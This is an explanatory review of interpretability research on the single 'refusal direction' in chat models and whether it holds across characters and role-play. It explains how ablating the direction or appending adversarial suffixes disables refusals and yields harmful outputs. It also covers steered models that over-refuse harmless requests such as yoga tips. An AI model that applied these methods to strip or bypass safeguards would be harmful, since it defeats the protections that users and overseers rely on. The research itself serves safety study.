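# Whether one refusal direction works across prompts, formats and role-play

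## Background on refusals, activations and characters

A chat model is a large language model that holds a conversation with a user. Developers train most chat models to turn down certain requests, such as those for help with a crime, and researchers call such a reply a refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and alter. They found that refusal in each model depends on a single direction in its internal activations. Removing the direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

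Those tests used the models in their ordinary role of helpful assistant. Chat models also play other characters on request, such as a pirate or a doctor in a hospital drama, and the same direction may not produce refusals when they do. Testing this would help show whether safety training affects only the assistant character or the whole model.

### How training produces the Assistant character

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict how text continues, using a vast collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads. To continue a story well, the model has to track what each character knows and wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, illustrate this in *The Persona Selection Model* with a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference while David secretly wants the same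 job. A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, can therefore write in many voices, none of which is the default.

In post-training, developers give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its parameters until the Assistant responds as they want, giving helpful, accurate answers and refusing to assist with harm. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods as fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification. After post-training, the model replies as the Assistant by default, but a prompt can call for a different character.

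Marks and colleagues hold that post-training mostly selects and refines a character that the base model could already produce. Lu and colleagues offer some support. In two chat models, they computed the Assistant Axis, the direction from the average of many played characters to the default Assistant, and then added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. This made the base models write more often as therapists and consultants when completing sentences about the speaker's job. So part of the Assistant predates post-training, though nobody knows how much. Marks and colleagues concede that current tools may find inherited features more easily than new ones, which would bias the evidence toward their view.

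Nearly all post-training examples are Assistant turns, so the refusals among them are equally consistent with the lesson that the Assistant declines a request and the lesson that the model declines it, whatever character it is playing.

### From the request to the reply

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token starts out as a list of numbers, and the model then passes these lists through a stack of layers. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the list for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then

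$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{attention}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}_i^{(l)}$$

The attention term brings in information only from the token itself and the tokens before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. A token's activation at a layer is the value of that total there. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process. Zhong and Li (2026) used two models of modest size in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token.

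The model receives a conversation as a single string of tokens, in which the chat template marks who is speaking. A marker opens the user's turn, the request follows, a second marker closes the turn, and a third opens the assistant's. Many templates also begin with a slot for a system prompt, which holds standing instructions and often, in research, a description of a character for the model to play. The model's response can depend heavily on this formatting. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without a template, the model continued the text as if it were a line in a programming notebook file, rather than responding as the Assistant and writing the poem.

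The assistant-start tokens are all the template tokens between the end of the request and the first word of the reply, including the marker that closes the user's turn. Arditi and colleagues call them post-instruction tokens. They are a convenient place to examine activations because the model has processed the whole request by then but has not yet generated any of the reply. The tokens are also identical for every request, so any difference in their activations must have come through attention from the text before them.

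Role-play also leaves the assistant-start tokens unchanged. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) defines a role-play wrapper as a persona, a scenario and instructions for the response, which together surround a request. All of this text comes before the assistant-start tokens, so the template still labels the response as the assistant's, even when the user has asked the model to play a pirate.

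### Directions, projection and cosine similarity

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Calling a concept a direction in that space means that moving a point along a particular line makes the concept more or less present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the step from "man" to "woman", so one vector represents the change of gender. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes each activation as a sum of vectors, one for every concept it encodes.

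Not every concept corresponds to a single direction. Lee and colleagues cite work showing that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. They also cite a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Simple linear classifiers recovered the colour of the stone on a square with an accuracy of only 62 to 75 per cent. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the classifiers predicted whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model had a direction for whose stone it was, rather than for its colour. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, concept and set of texts. A refusal direction that works on plain requests may therefore not work inside a story.

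Projection and cosine similarity recur throughout this subject, and vectors of two numbers are enough to show both. Let the direction be $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. The projection of an activation onto $r$ is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The cosine similarity is the projection divided by the activation's length.

| Activation | Projection onto r | Cosine similarity with r |
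|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 1 |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −5 | −1 |

Projection measures how much of a direction an activation contains, while cosine similarity measures how closely the two line up, whatever their size. For the direction $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, the activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) both have a cosine similarity of 1, but their projections are 5 and 10. Directional ablation brings the projection to zero, so (4, 3) becomes (1.12, −0.84) after subtracting $4.8r$. Activation addition raises the projection. For example, adding $5r$ to (4, −3) gives (7, 1) and raises the projection from 0 to 5.

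Cosines in real models need careful interpretation because almost any two directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.016 in size. In Llama, Zhong and Li measured a cosine of −0.18 between the refusal direction and a persona direction for a compliant character. This alignment is weak, but about ten times what chance would give. Moving the activation one unit along the persona direction also moves it 0.18 units backwards along the refusal direction, and whether this matters depends on how far an experimenter moves the activation.

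### Reading a direction and intervening on it

Even if a classifier can detect from a model's activations whether a request is harmful, the model may not use this information to produce its reply. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and criticise the literature for often conflating the two. A classifier's high score can mislead even about formation, because the classifier may have memorised which words go with which label.

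Showing that a model uses a feature requires an intervention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues with an early version, which removes the direction from which a feature can be read and measures how much the model's performance changes. If performance does not change, the model was not relying on that direction. Directional ablation and activation addition apply the same kind of test to refusal. A large enough disturbance will change any behaviour, so careful experimenters also repeat the operation with a random direction, as Zhong and Li did.

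Even a clean intervention on a direction doesn't establish what the direction represents. Experimenters usually compute a direction by contrasting two sets of prompts, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that any other difference between the sets can contaminate the result. Harmful and harmless requests, for example, may differ in topic and tone as well as in whether the model refuses them. Arditi and colleagues write that they named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and that it might represent "harm", "danger" or something with no simple name.

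### Four outcomes of a harmful request

A model may respond to a harmful request in one of four ways. It may refuse, redirect harmlessly by discussing the subject without supplying anything dangerous, comply by giving harmful help, or produce incoherent output. The last can happen when an experimenter has altered the model's activations.

The simplest way to count refusals is to search replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", but these phrases don't reliably show whether a reply is harmful. Arditi and colleagues print two examples from models whose refusal direction they had disabled. A Llama-3 model's reply to a request for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat began with an offer to help, then explained that the Earth is round. The reply was harmless but contained no refusal phrase. A Qwen model's reply opened with a standard refusal but then outlined the requested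 wrongdoing, and a phrase search would count it as a refusal. Arditi and colleagues therefore added a second score from a separate model, Llama Guard 2, which rates each reply as safe or unsafe.

Other researchers draw the lines elsewhere, and their figures are hard to compare without knowing where.

| Outcome | Arditi and colleagues | Zhong and Li | *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* |
|---|---|---|---|
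| Refusal | refusal phrase, safe | refusal | refusal |
| Harmless redirection | no refusal phrase, safe | degenerate | other |
| Harmful compliance | no refusal phrase, unsafe | bypass | harmful compliance |
| Incoherent output | no refusal phrase, usually safe | degenerate | other |

The "degenerate" label is questionable. Zhong and Li search the first 500 characters of a reply for refusal phrases, ask two automated judges whether the remaining replies are harmful, and call everything left over degenerate, which they describe as typically incoherent or off-topic. But 25.9 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's replies received this label before any intervention. An unmodified chat model does not produce nonsense that often, so most of those replies were presumably harmless redirections, or refusals in words that the search missed.

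An experiment can appear to show different things depending on whether it counts refusals or harmful replies. Lu and colleagues gave three models prompts that assigned them personas likely to comply with harmful requests, and pushed the activations towards the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis. Harmful replies became much rarer, while refusals rose only slightly, and only in some of the models. The models mostly still answered, but harmlessly, so counting only refusals would have missed most of the improvement. For example, Llama 3.3 70B, playing an extremist asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, suggested vandalism without steering, and boycotts and complaints to regulators with it.

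### Refusing in character and out of character

In role-play, a character can refuse a request within the story, or the model can stop playing the character and refuse as itself. For example, a model might be playing a pharmacist whose customer asks for an untraceable poison. The pharmacist might order the customer out of the shop and the story would continue, or the model might drop the role and say that it is an AI and cannot continue. Neither reply helps the user obtain a poison.

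The second kind is easy to attribute because the model has returned to the Assistant character. An in-character refusal is ambiguous. The model's general mechanism for refusing may have acted, with the reply worded in the pharmacist's voice, or the model may only have predicted that a decent pharmacist would say no, as it would for a character in a novel. Telling these apart requires looking at the activations, because the reply could read the same either way.

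Phrase searches work especially badly in role-play. They detect refusals in which the model says it is an AI, but miss those in which a character refuses in some other way, such as a pharmacist who points at the door. They also produce false positives. The list that Arditi and colleagues used contains "I can't" and matches it anywhere in a reply, so a story in which a sailor cries "I can't swim" is counted as a refusal.

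Lu and colleagues come closest to a usable scheme for labelling replies. They had a language model sort replies into full role-playing, where the model takes on the character and never mentions being an AI; partial role-playing, where it shows some of the character's traits but still identifies as an AI; and no role-playing. But they built the labels to measure how well a model adopts a role, and the last category covers both refusals and plain failures to take the part. A study of refusal in role-play needs to judge both which of the four outcomes each reply is and who is speaking.

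Three accounts differ on whether the refusal direction still governs refusal when a chat model plays a character other than the Assistant. On the per-character account, post-training taught refusal as a trait of the Assistant, and other characters need not share it. Marks and colleagues similarly describe a preference against answering harmful queries as belonging to the Assistant. On the model-wide account, one mechanism serves every character, like a filter on all of the model's output. On the gated account, which is how Zhong and Li interpret their experiments, the characters share one mechanism, but the character being played affects whether it acts.

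## How the refusal direction is found and tested

All three accounts start from the experiments that Arditi and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

The team's forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview of the paper, describes an earlier search for the neurons and attention heads that produce refusals. (Attention heads are the units within attention that carry information between tokens.) The search gave them a rough outline but little insight. They then tried a simpler hypothesis, that many different harmful requests produce the same feature in the model's intermediate layers, and that this feature makes the model write a refusal. If so, erasing the feature should prevent refusals, and inserting it should cause them.

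According to the post, Zou and colleagues (2023) had already added a harmfulness direction to the activations of the chat model Vicuna 13B, which raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. They did not report whether removing a direction could stop refusals. Rimsky and colleagues (2023) changed models' answers to multiple-choice questions about refusal, but could not stop the models from refusing when they wrote freely.

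### Averaging over harmful and harmless prompts

Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions from four safety-testing datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. They set aside another 32 of each kind for validation, and removed any instructions that also appeared in their final tests. They ran every training prompt through the model and recorded the activations at each layer and each assistant-start token.

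For token position $i$ and layer $l$, the average activations on the harmful and harmless prompts are

$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmful}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmless}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

and the difference in means is

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with a harmful mean of (3, 1) and a harmless mean of (1, 1). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives $r = (2, 0)$. The second entry is 0 because the second number has the same average in both sets. The length of $r$ is 2, the distance between the two means, and dividing $r$ by this length gives the unit vector $\hat r = (1, 0)$.

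Averaging cancels much of what varies between harmful requests, such as topic or length, and subtraction removes what the harmful and harmless sets share, such as the chat template. Other consistent differences between the sets remain, such as any difference in style between safety tests and a general-purpose dataset. The models also refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so this comparison cannot separate recognising harm from refusing.

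The forum post also describes plots of the activations along their principal components, the directions in which a set of points varies most. The first component alone separated harmful from harmless prompts, and beyond a certain layer it matched the difference in means. This supports the claim that refusal occupies one dimension, but less strongly than the team thought, because the plots contained only these two sets of prompts. Any large, consistent difference between the sets would dominate the first component, whether or not the model used it to refuse.

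### Removing and adding the direction

Directional ablation replaces each activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - \hat r(\hat r^\top x)$$

The term in brackets is the projection of $x$ onto $\hat r$. In the two-number example, a harmful request with the activation (2.5, 0.7) has a projection of 2.5, so ablation produces (0, 0.7). Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every token position and every layer, after both the attention step and the MLP. If they had ablated it at only one layer, later layers could have written it back into the residual stream.

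Activation addition uses the original vector, with its length intact:

$$x' = x + r$$

Adding $r$ to a harmless request's activation of (1.2, 0.9) gives (3.2, 0.9), close to the harmful mean. The experimenters add $r$ at all token positions, but only at the layer it came from, and the residual stream carries the change to later layers. The distance between the two means sets the size of the change, so they do not have to increase it until the model refuses. In the forum post, they instead set the projection onto the refusal direction to its average on harmful prompts, which would turn (1.2, 0.9) into (3, 0.9).

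Ablation sets an activation's projection to 0, while the harmless mean in the example has a projection of 1, so an ablated harmful activation still differs from a typical harmless one. Subtracting $r$ instead would move the harmful activation (2.5, 0.7) to (0.5, 0.7), which is nearer the harmless mean. But it would also move the harmless activation (1.2, 0.9) to (−0.8, 0.9), farther from its starting point than ablation would. Ablation therefore disturbs harmless prompts less in this example, which makes it easier to tell a loss of refusal from general damage.

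### Choosing one direction from many candidates

A model with 32 layers and five assistant-start tokens yields 160 differences in means. Arditi and colleagues compared the candidates on the validation prompts. Writing out full replies for each would have been slow, so they measured the probability $P$ that the reply's first token is one that usually opens a refusal. For the Llama models that token is "I", as in "I cannot", and for Qwen it is "I" or "As". They converted the probability into log-odds:

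$$\text{refusal metric} = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A value of 0 means even odds, and each step down makes a refusal less likely.

They chose the candidate whose ablation gave the lowest average on the 32 harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the candidate had to raise the average on the 32 harmless prompts above 0. Ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged, with an average KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) below 0.1. The candidate also had to come from the first 80 per cent of layers, because a direction close to the output may simply encode the word "I", and removing it would stop the model from writing that word without affecting whatever leads it to refuse.

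The appendix gives the chosen direction for each model. Token positions count back from the end of the template, and layers count from 0.

| Model | Token position | Layer / total layers | Refusal metric on harmful prompts after ablation | Refusal metric on harmless prompts after addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | −1 | 15/24 | −4.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 7B | −1 | 17/32 | −5.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 14B | −1 | 23/40 | −5.1 | 1.6 |
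| Qwen 72B | −1 | 62/80 | −4.2 | 1.9 |
| Yi 6B | −5 | 20/32 | −6.7 | 2.0 |
| Yi 34B | −1 | 37/60 | −11.1 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2B | −2 | 10/18 | −14.4 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 7B | −1 | 14/28 | −12.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | −1 | 14/32 | −5.3 | 5.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | −1 | 26/40 | −4.4 | 2.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | −1 | 21/80 | −4.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | −5 | 12/32 | −9.7 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | −5 | 25/80 | −7.8 | 0.1 |

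Even the weakest result after ablation, a value of −4.2 for Qwen 72B, corresponds to a probability of about 1.4 per cent that the reply opens like a refusal. Results for addition varied more, and Llama-3 70B only just met the condition, with a value equivalent to about 53 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the same validation prompts were also used to choose the direction from the candidates.

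The best layer also varied, from about a quarter of the way through Llama-2 70B to more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B, so no fixed depth would have worked for every model.

The selection step also depends on how the Assistant character words its refusals. An AI assistant's refusals often start with "I cannot", but a pirate character's could start with almost any word. The procedure therefore finds the direction that best controls refusals in the Assistant's usual wording. A different direction might work better for other characters, but the procedure would not find it.

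### Results in 13 models

The 13 models had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Developers had aligned the Qwen and Yi models by fine-tuning on examples, and the Gemma and Llama models by preference optimisation, which trains a model to give replies that people or other judges prefer. A result that held in only one of these groups might have been due to how that group was trained.

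For the ablation test, Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark covering ten categories that include fraud, malware and disinformation. For the addition test, they used 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. They generated replies of at most 512 tokens, always taking the model's most probable next token, and scored each reply separately for refusal and safety.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals and led to unsafe replies. Llama-3 70B, for example, normally refused to write an article falsely claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin, but with the direction removed it wrote a sensational exposé of an invented president. With 100 requests, the standard error of each rate is at most 5 percentage points, far too small to explain changes this large.

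Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions too. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that the poses could strain the body. In an example from the forum post, it would not name five books about machine learning because people can use machine learning for malicious purposes. These replies are wrong but fluent, and each gives a reason that would suit a dangerous request, which would be unlikely if adding the direction had merely broken the model.

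Ablation could also have stopped refusals by damaging the model in general. To check, Arditi and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on models whose weights they had edited to have the same effect as ablation. Scores for knowledge and reasoning fell by less than 1 per cent on average. Some fell further, such as Qwen 7B's score on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems, which dropped by 6.3 points.

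The refusal direction also affects some answers that involve no refusal. Once altered, all 13 models lost 1.0 to 5.9 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. One question is based on the premise that the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B rejected that premise, while the altered version suggested reasons for official secrecy.

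### System prompts can limit harmful replies after ablation

Arditi and colleagues tested six of the altered models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark with its own classifier for harmful replies. They ran each test with the model's default system prompt and again without it.

| Model | Harmful replies, unaltered, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
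|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

For Llama-2 7B, removing the system prompt raised the number of harmful replies to the 159 requests from about 36 to about 127. For Qwen 7B, the same change lowered the number from about 126 to 119, a difference small enough to be chance.

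Llama-2's default system prompt is long and tells the model to be safe and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only tells the model that it is a helpful assistant. Arditi and colleagues at first proposed that ablation removes a model's own tendency to refuse but not its ability to follow instructions, which would explain why Llama-2 still followed the instruction to be safe. They revised this explanation in the final version of the paper after testing a range of system prompts, so the cause of the difference between the models is less well established than its size.

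The forum post cites Zheng and colleagues (2024), who found that harmful and harmless requests stay separable whatever the system prompt. They found that the prompt shifts the activations in another direction, which more directly influences whether the model refuses.

HarmBench counts harmful replies, so these figures do not show how many of the other replies were refusals rather than harmless redirections. But they show that context can matter a great deal after ablation. Researchers often put a character's description in the system prompt, and a description of a scrupulous doctor could work like Llama-2's safety instructions. If a model playing that doctor still declined a request after ablation, it might simply be following the description.

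### Whether the direction is necessary and sufficient

Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. "Necessary" is weaker here than in logic, where it allows no exceptions. It means that removing the direction, while leaving the rest of the model intact, makes refusals rare on the requests tested. Other safeguards can remain, such as Llama-2's system prompt.

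The direction is also "sufficient" for refusal only in a limited sense. Adding it at its usual strength makes a chat model refuse harmless instructions, but the refusal still depends on later layers turning that activation into words. The team wrote in the forum post that they did not fully understand how a model computes the direction from a harmful request, or how the direction leads to the text of a refusal.

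These tests also do not show that the direction is the only one. If refusal depended on several directions together, removing any one of them could stop it. *experiments on refusal shape in llms*, a forum post that reproduces the selection procedure, notes that the procedure confirmed that a refusal direction exists, but not that it is the only one. Later studies have found more than one.

Each request was a single message to the model's default character, and nearly all the harmful ones stated their purpose openly. The result therefore doesn't show whether ablation would also stop refusals when the model plays another character, such as a pirate, or whether addition would make that character refuse harmless requests, such as one for directions to the harbour. The team also warned that the pattern might not hold in larger models with different training.

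### Controls with random directions

When adding a direction to a model's activations stops the model from refusing, the cause may be the direction's connection with refusal or just the size of the change. Adding random directions of the same length helps to tell these apart.

Random directions can weaken refusal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added them to models from the Llama-3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon families as the models responded to 100 JailbreakBench requests. Harmful compliance rose from 0 per cent to between 2 and 27 per cent, depending on the model. Accidental overlap with the refusal direction does not explain this well, because 387 of 1,000 random directions produced harmful compliance on at least five requests, and very few random directions point close to any given direction.

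Steering with directions unrelated to refusal can also weaken it. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering Qwen 14B towards "self-awareness" raised its rate of harmful compliance from 4 to 42 per cent. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that directions learned from benign data, such as one for producing a particular file format, also weakened refusal. They made the usual opening words of a refusal less likely and moved the model's representations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. If adding a persona direction reduces refusals, that is therefore weak evidence that the persona is linked to refusal, unless the reduction is clearly larger than comparable random directions produce.

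Arditi and colleagues do not report a control with random directions. This matters little for their addition test, since adding random directions tends to make models comply with harmful requests, whereas adding $r$ made them refuse harmless ones. The ablation test is harder to judge. Without a system prompt, removing $r$ led to harmful replies on 61 to 80 per cent of HarmBench requests. Adding random directions did so on at most 27 per cent of requests, but that figure comes from a different benchmark and from adding vectors rather than removing one.

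A random direction is also a weak control for ablation. Most random directions are nearly at right angles to an activation, so removing one typically takes away less than 2 per cent of the activation's length in any one place, and almost any behaviour should be unaffected. A stronger control would be the difference in mean activation between two sets of harmless prompts, such as recipes and travel questions, because that direction carries information the model may use. If removing it left refusals intact, the effect of removing the refusal direction would look more specific.

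### How an adversarial suffix suppresses the direction

The experiments so far changed activations directly. Arditi and colleagues also examined adversarial suffixes, which stop a model from refusing through text alone. An adversarial suffix is a string, often meaningless to a reader, that an automated search has found to make a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request.

Researchers took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B normally refused and ran each one in three forms: alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last assistant-start token, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the requests alone and with the random suffix, but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix. Since the random suffix didn't cause this drop, adding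 just any text isn't enough to produce it.

They then looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction at this token. With a random suffix, these heads attended mainly to the request. The adversarial suffix shifted their attention from the request to itself, so less of the information that normally produces the direction reached the start of the reply.

An optimised suffix can therefore prevent a refusal without changing the model's weights. The mechanism for refusing is still there, but the harmful request no longer triggers it. The analysis covers one suffix and one small model, so it shows only that this can happen. A role-play wrapper might have a similar effect, although a readable story may work quite differently from an optimised string.

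### The direction in base models

All 13 chat models had gone through safety training, which might have created the refusal direction from nothing. In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues took refusal directions from chat models and measured how strongly the activations of the corresponding base models aligned with them. Harmful and harmless instructions separated along these directions in the base models too. The researchers concluded that post-training probably uses a representation that pretraining had already produced, rather than creating the direction itself.

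This fits the earlier forum post, which cites research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing circuitry. But separation in a base model shows only that its activations differ between the two kinds of request. A base model needs some representation of harm to predict what a villain or a police officer would write next. It can have that representation without using it to refuse.

The base-model result therefore does not settle whether the per-character account is right. Post-training may have connected this inherited representation to refusal for the Assistant alone or for every character. Comparing activations on plain instructions cannot distinguish these two possibilities, because the character is the same in every prompt.

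## Whether one direction covers every kind of refusal, language and architecture

Arditi and colleagues' experiments left open whether other directions also control refusal. Their prompts were in English, nearly all the refusals concerned harm, and every model was a transformer, the standard design built around attention. Later researchers varied each of these conditions.

### Several directions can control refusal

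Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They start from a random direction $r$ and adjust it in small steps to reduce a total error, or loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablation}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{addition}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

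The ablation loss is low when removing $r$ makes the model answer harmful requests. The addition loss is low when adding $r$ makes it refuse harmless ones. The retain loss is low when removing $r$ leaves its replies to harmless requests unchanged. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each loss counts.

In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, the optimised directions removed refusals about as well as the difference in means, with fewer side effects. Removing the difference in means lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. An imprecise direction, rather than the loss of refusal, therefore probably caused some of the drop in accuracy that Arditi and colleagues found on this test.

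The team then looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They described each region as a cone, built from directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to one another:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

If $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative, so it contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). Requiring nonnegative weights excludes directions that would partly work against refusal.

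To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it and ablated each one in turn. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although more of the sampled directions performed badly as the number of dimensions rose. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported more dimensions than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more room for separate directions, since the 14B model uses 5,120 numbers per token and the 1.5B model uses 1,536.

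All the directions in a cone might disrupt the same refusal mechanism in slightly different ways, so a cone doesn't by itself show that a model has several mechanisms.

### Why directions at right angles can still interact

If $r$ and $v$ are at right angles, removing the component along $v$ leaves an activation's projection onto $r$ unchanged. This holds only at the point of the intervention, because later layers compute their outputs from the altered activation.

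Suppose $v = (1, 0)$, $r = (0, 1)$, and a later layer adds the first number of each activation to the second. The layer turns (2, 1) into (2, 3), which has a projection of 3 onto $r$. If an experimenter first ablates $v$, the layer receives (0, 1) and leaves it unchanged, so the projection onto $r$ is only 1. Ablating $v$ has reduced the projection onto $r$ by two thirds, although the two directions are at right angles.

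Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

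The team penalised violations of this test during optimisation and found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of one another and of the difference in means. Each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, however, ablating them together removed more refusals than ablating any one alone, and ablating four or more removed more than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers did not produce a similar gain. These results are good evidence that the independent directions affect partly separate processes.

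It is less clear that the model uses these directions in ordinary conversation, because optimisation can find a direction that disrupts refusal even if normal prompts hardly vary along it. The researchers tested whether text could affect one of the independent directions by optimising adversarial suffixes to suppress it. The suffixes did so, and produced harmful replies 36 per cent of the time. But ordinary requests may not have the same effect, since the suffixes were optimised for it. The researchers also used the difference-in-means direction to generate the target replies for every optimisation, which may have steered the search towards similar mechanisms.

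### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) returned to averaging but used a wider range of prompts. Chat models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. For example, a user may ask a text-only model for a drawing, or ask for a translation without supplying the passage. The team assembled eleven categories of prompts from four public datasets.

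| Reason for declining | Categories |
|---|---|
| Safety or content policy | general harmful requests, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, requests with safety concerns |
| Limits of the model | unsupported tasks, questions that treat the model as human |
| Missing or uncertain information | incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer |
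| Test of over-refusal | unsafe requests alongside safe ones that sound similar |

In Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, they computed each category's direction as a difference in means from 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 that did not. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between directions from different categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions from separate samples of the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.95, so sampling noise cannot explain the differences between categories. Most of the safety directions resembled one another more than they resembled the directions for missing information or the model's limits.

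Adding any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength, the models refused more harmful requests and also more harmless ones (over-refusal). At the strengths in the main results, most directions pushed both refusal rates above 90 per cent. Comparing directions at those strengths is not very informative, because a model that refuses nearly everything will look the same whichever direction caused it. Gemma's results at lower strengths are more useful.

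| Direction added to Gemma | Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Treating the model as human | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Unsupported tasks | 60 | 95% | 69% |
| No determinate answer | 60 | 98% | 71% |

At similar levels of over-refusal, the directions produced similar refusal rates, but those unrelated to safety needed about twice the strength. However, Gemma already refused at least 89 per cent of harmful requests at the weakest strength tested, which left little room for the directions to differ. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests was an exception: at the reported strength, it left both rates near 50 per cent, about the same as without steering.

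### Why steering does not reveal which direction a model uses

Overlap between the directions may explain why they steer so similarly. With a cosine similarity of 0.5, steering at a strength of 60 along the direction for unsupported tasks also steers at a strength of 30 along the direction for help with crimes. That would fit the table, where safety directions at a strength of 30 gave about the same results as other directions at 60.

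A direction can steer refusal just because it overlaps with one the model uses. Successful steering shows that changing activations along that direction affects later layers, but not that the activations move along it when the model refuses without steering.

Ablation is a better test because it can remove only what an activation already contains. For each model, Joad and colleagues gathered prompts from all eleven categories that the model normally refused, then measured how many it stopped refusing after ablation. They compared directions computed from single categories with one computed from a mixture of all eleven.

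| Model | Refusals removed by single-category directions | Refusals removed by the mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.9–73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.1–39.1% | 69.5% |
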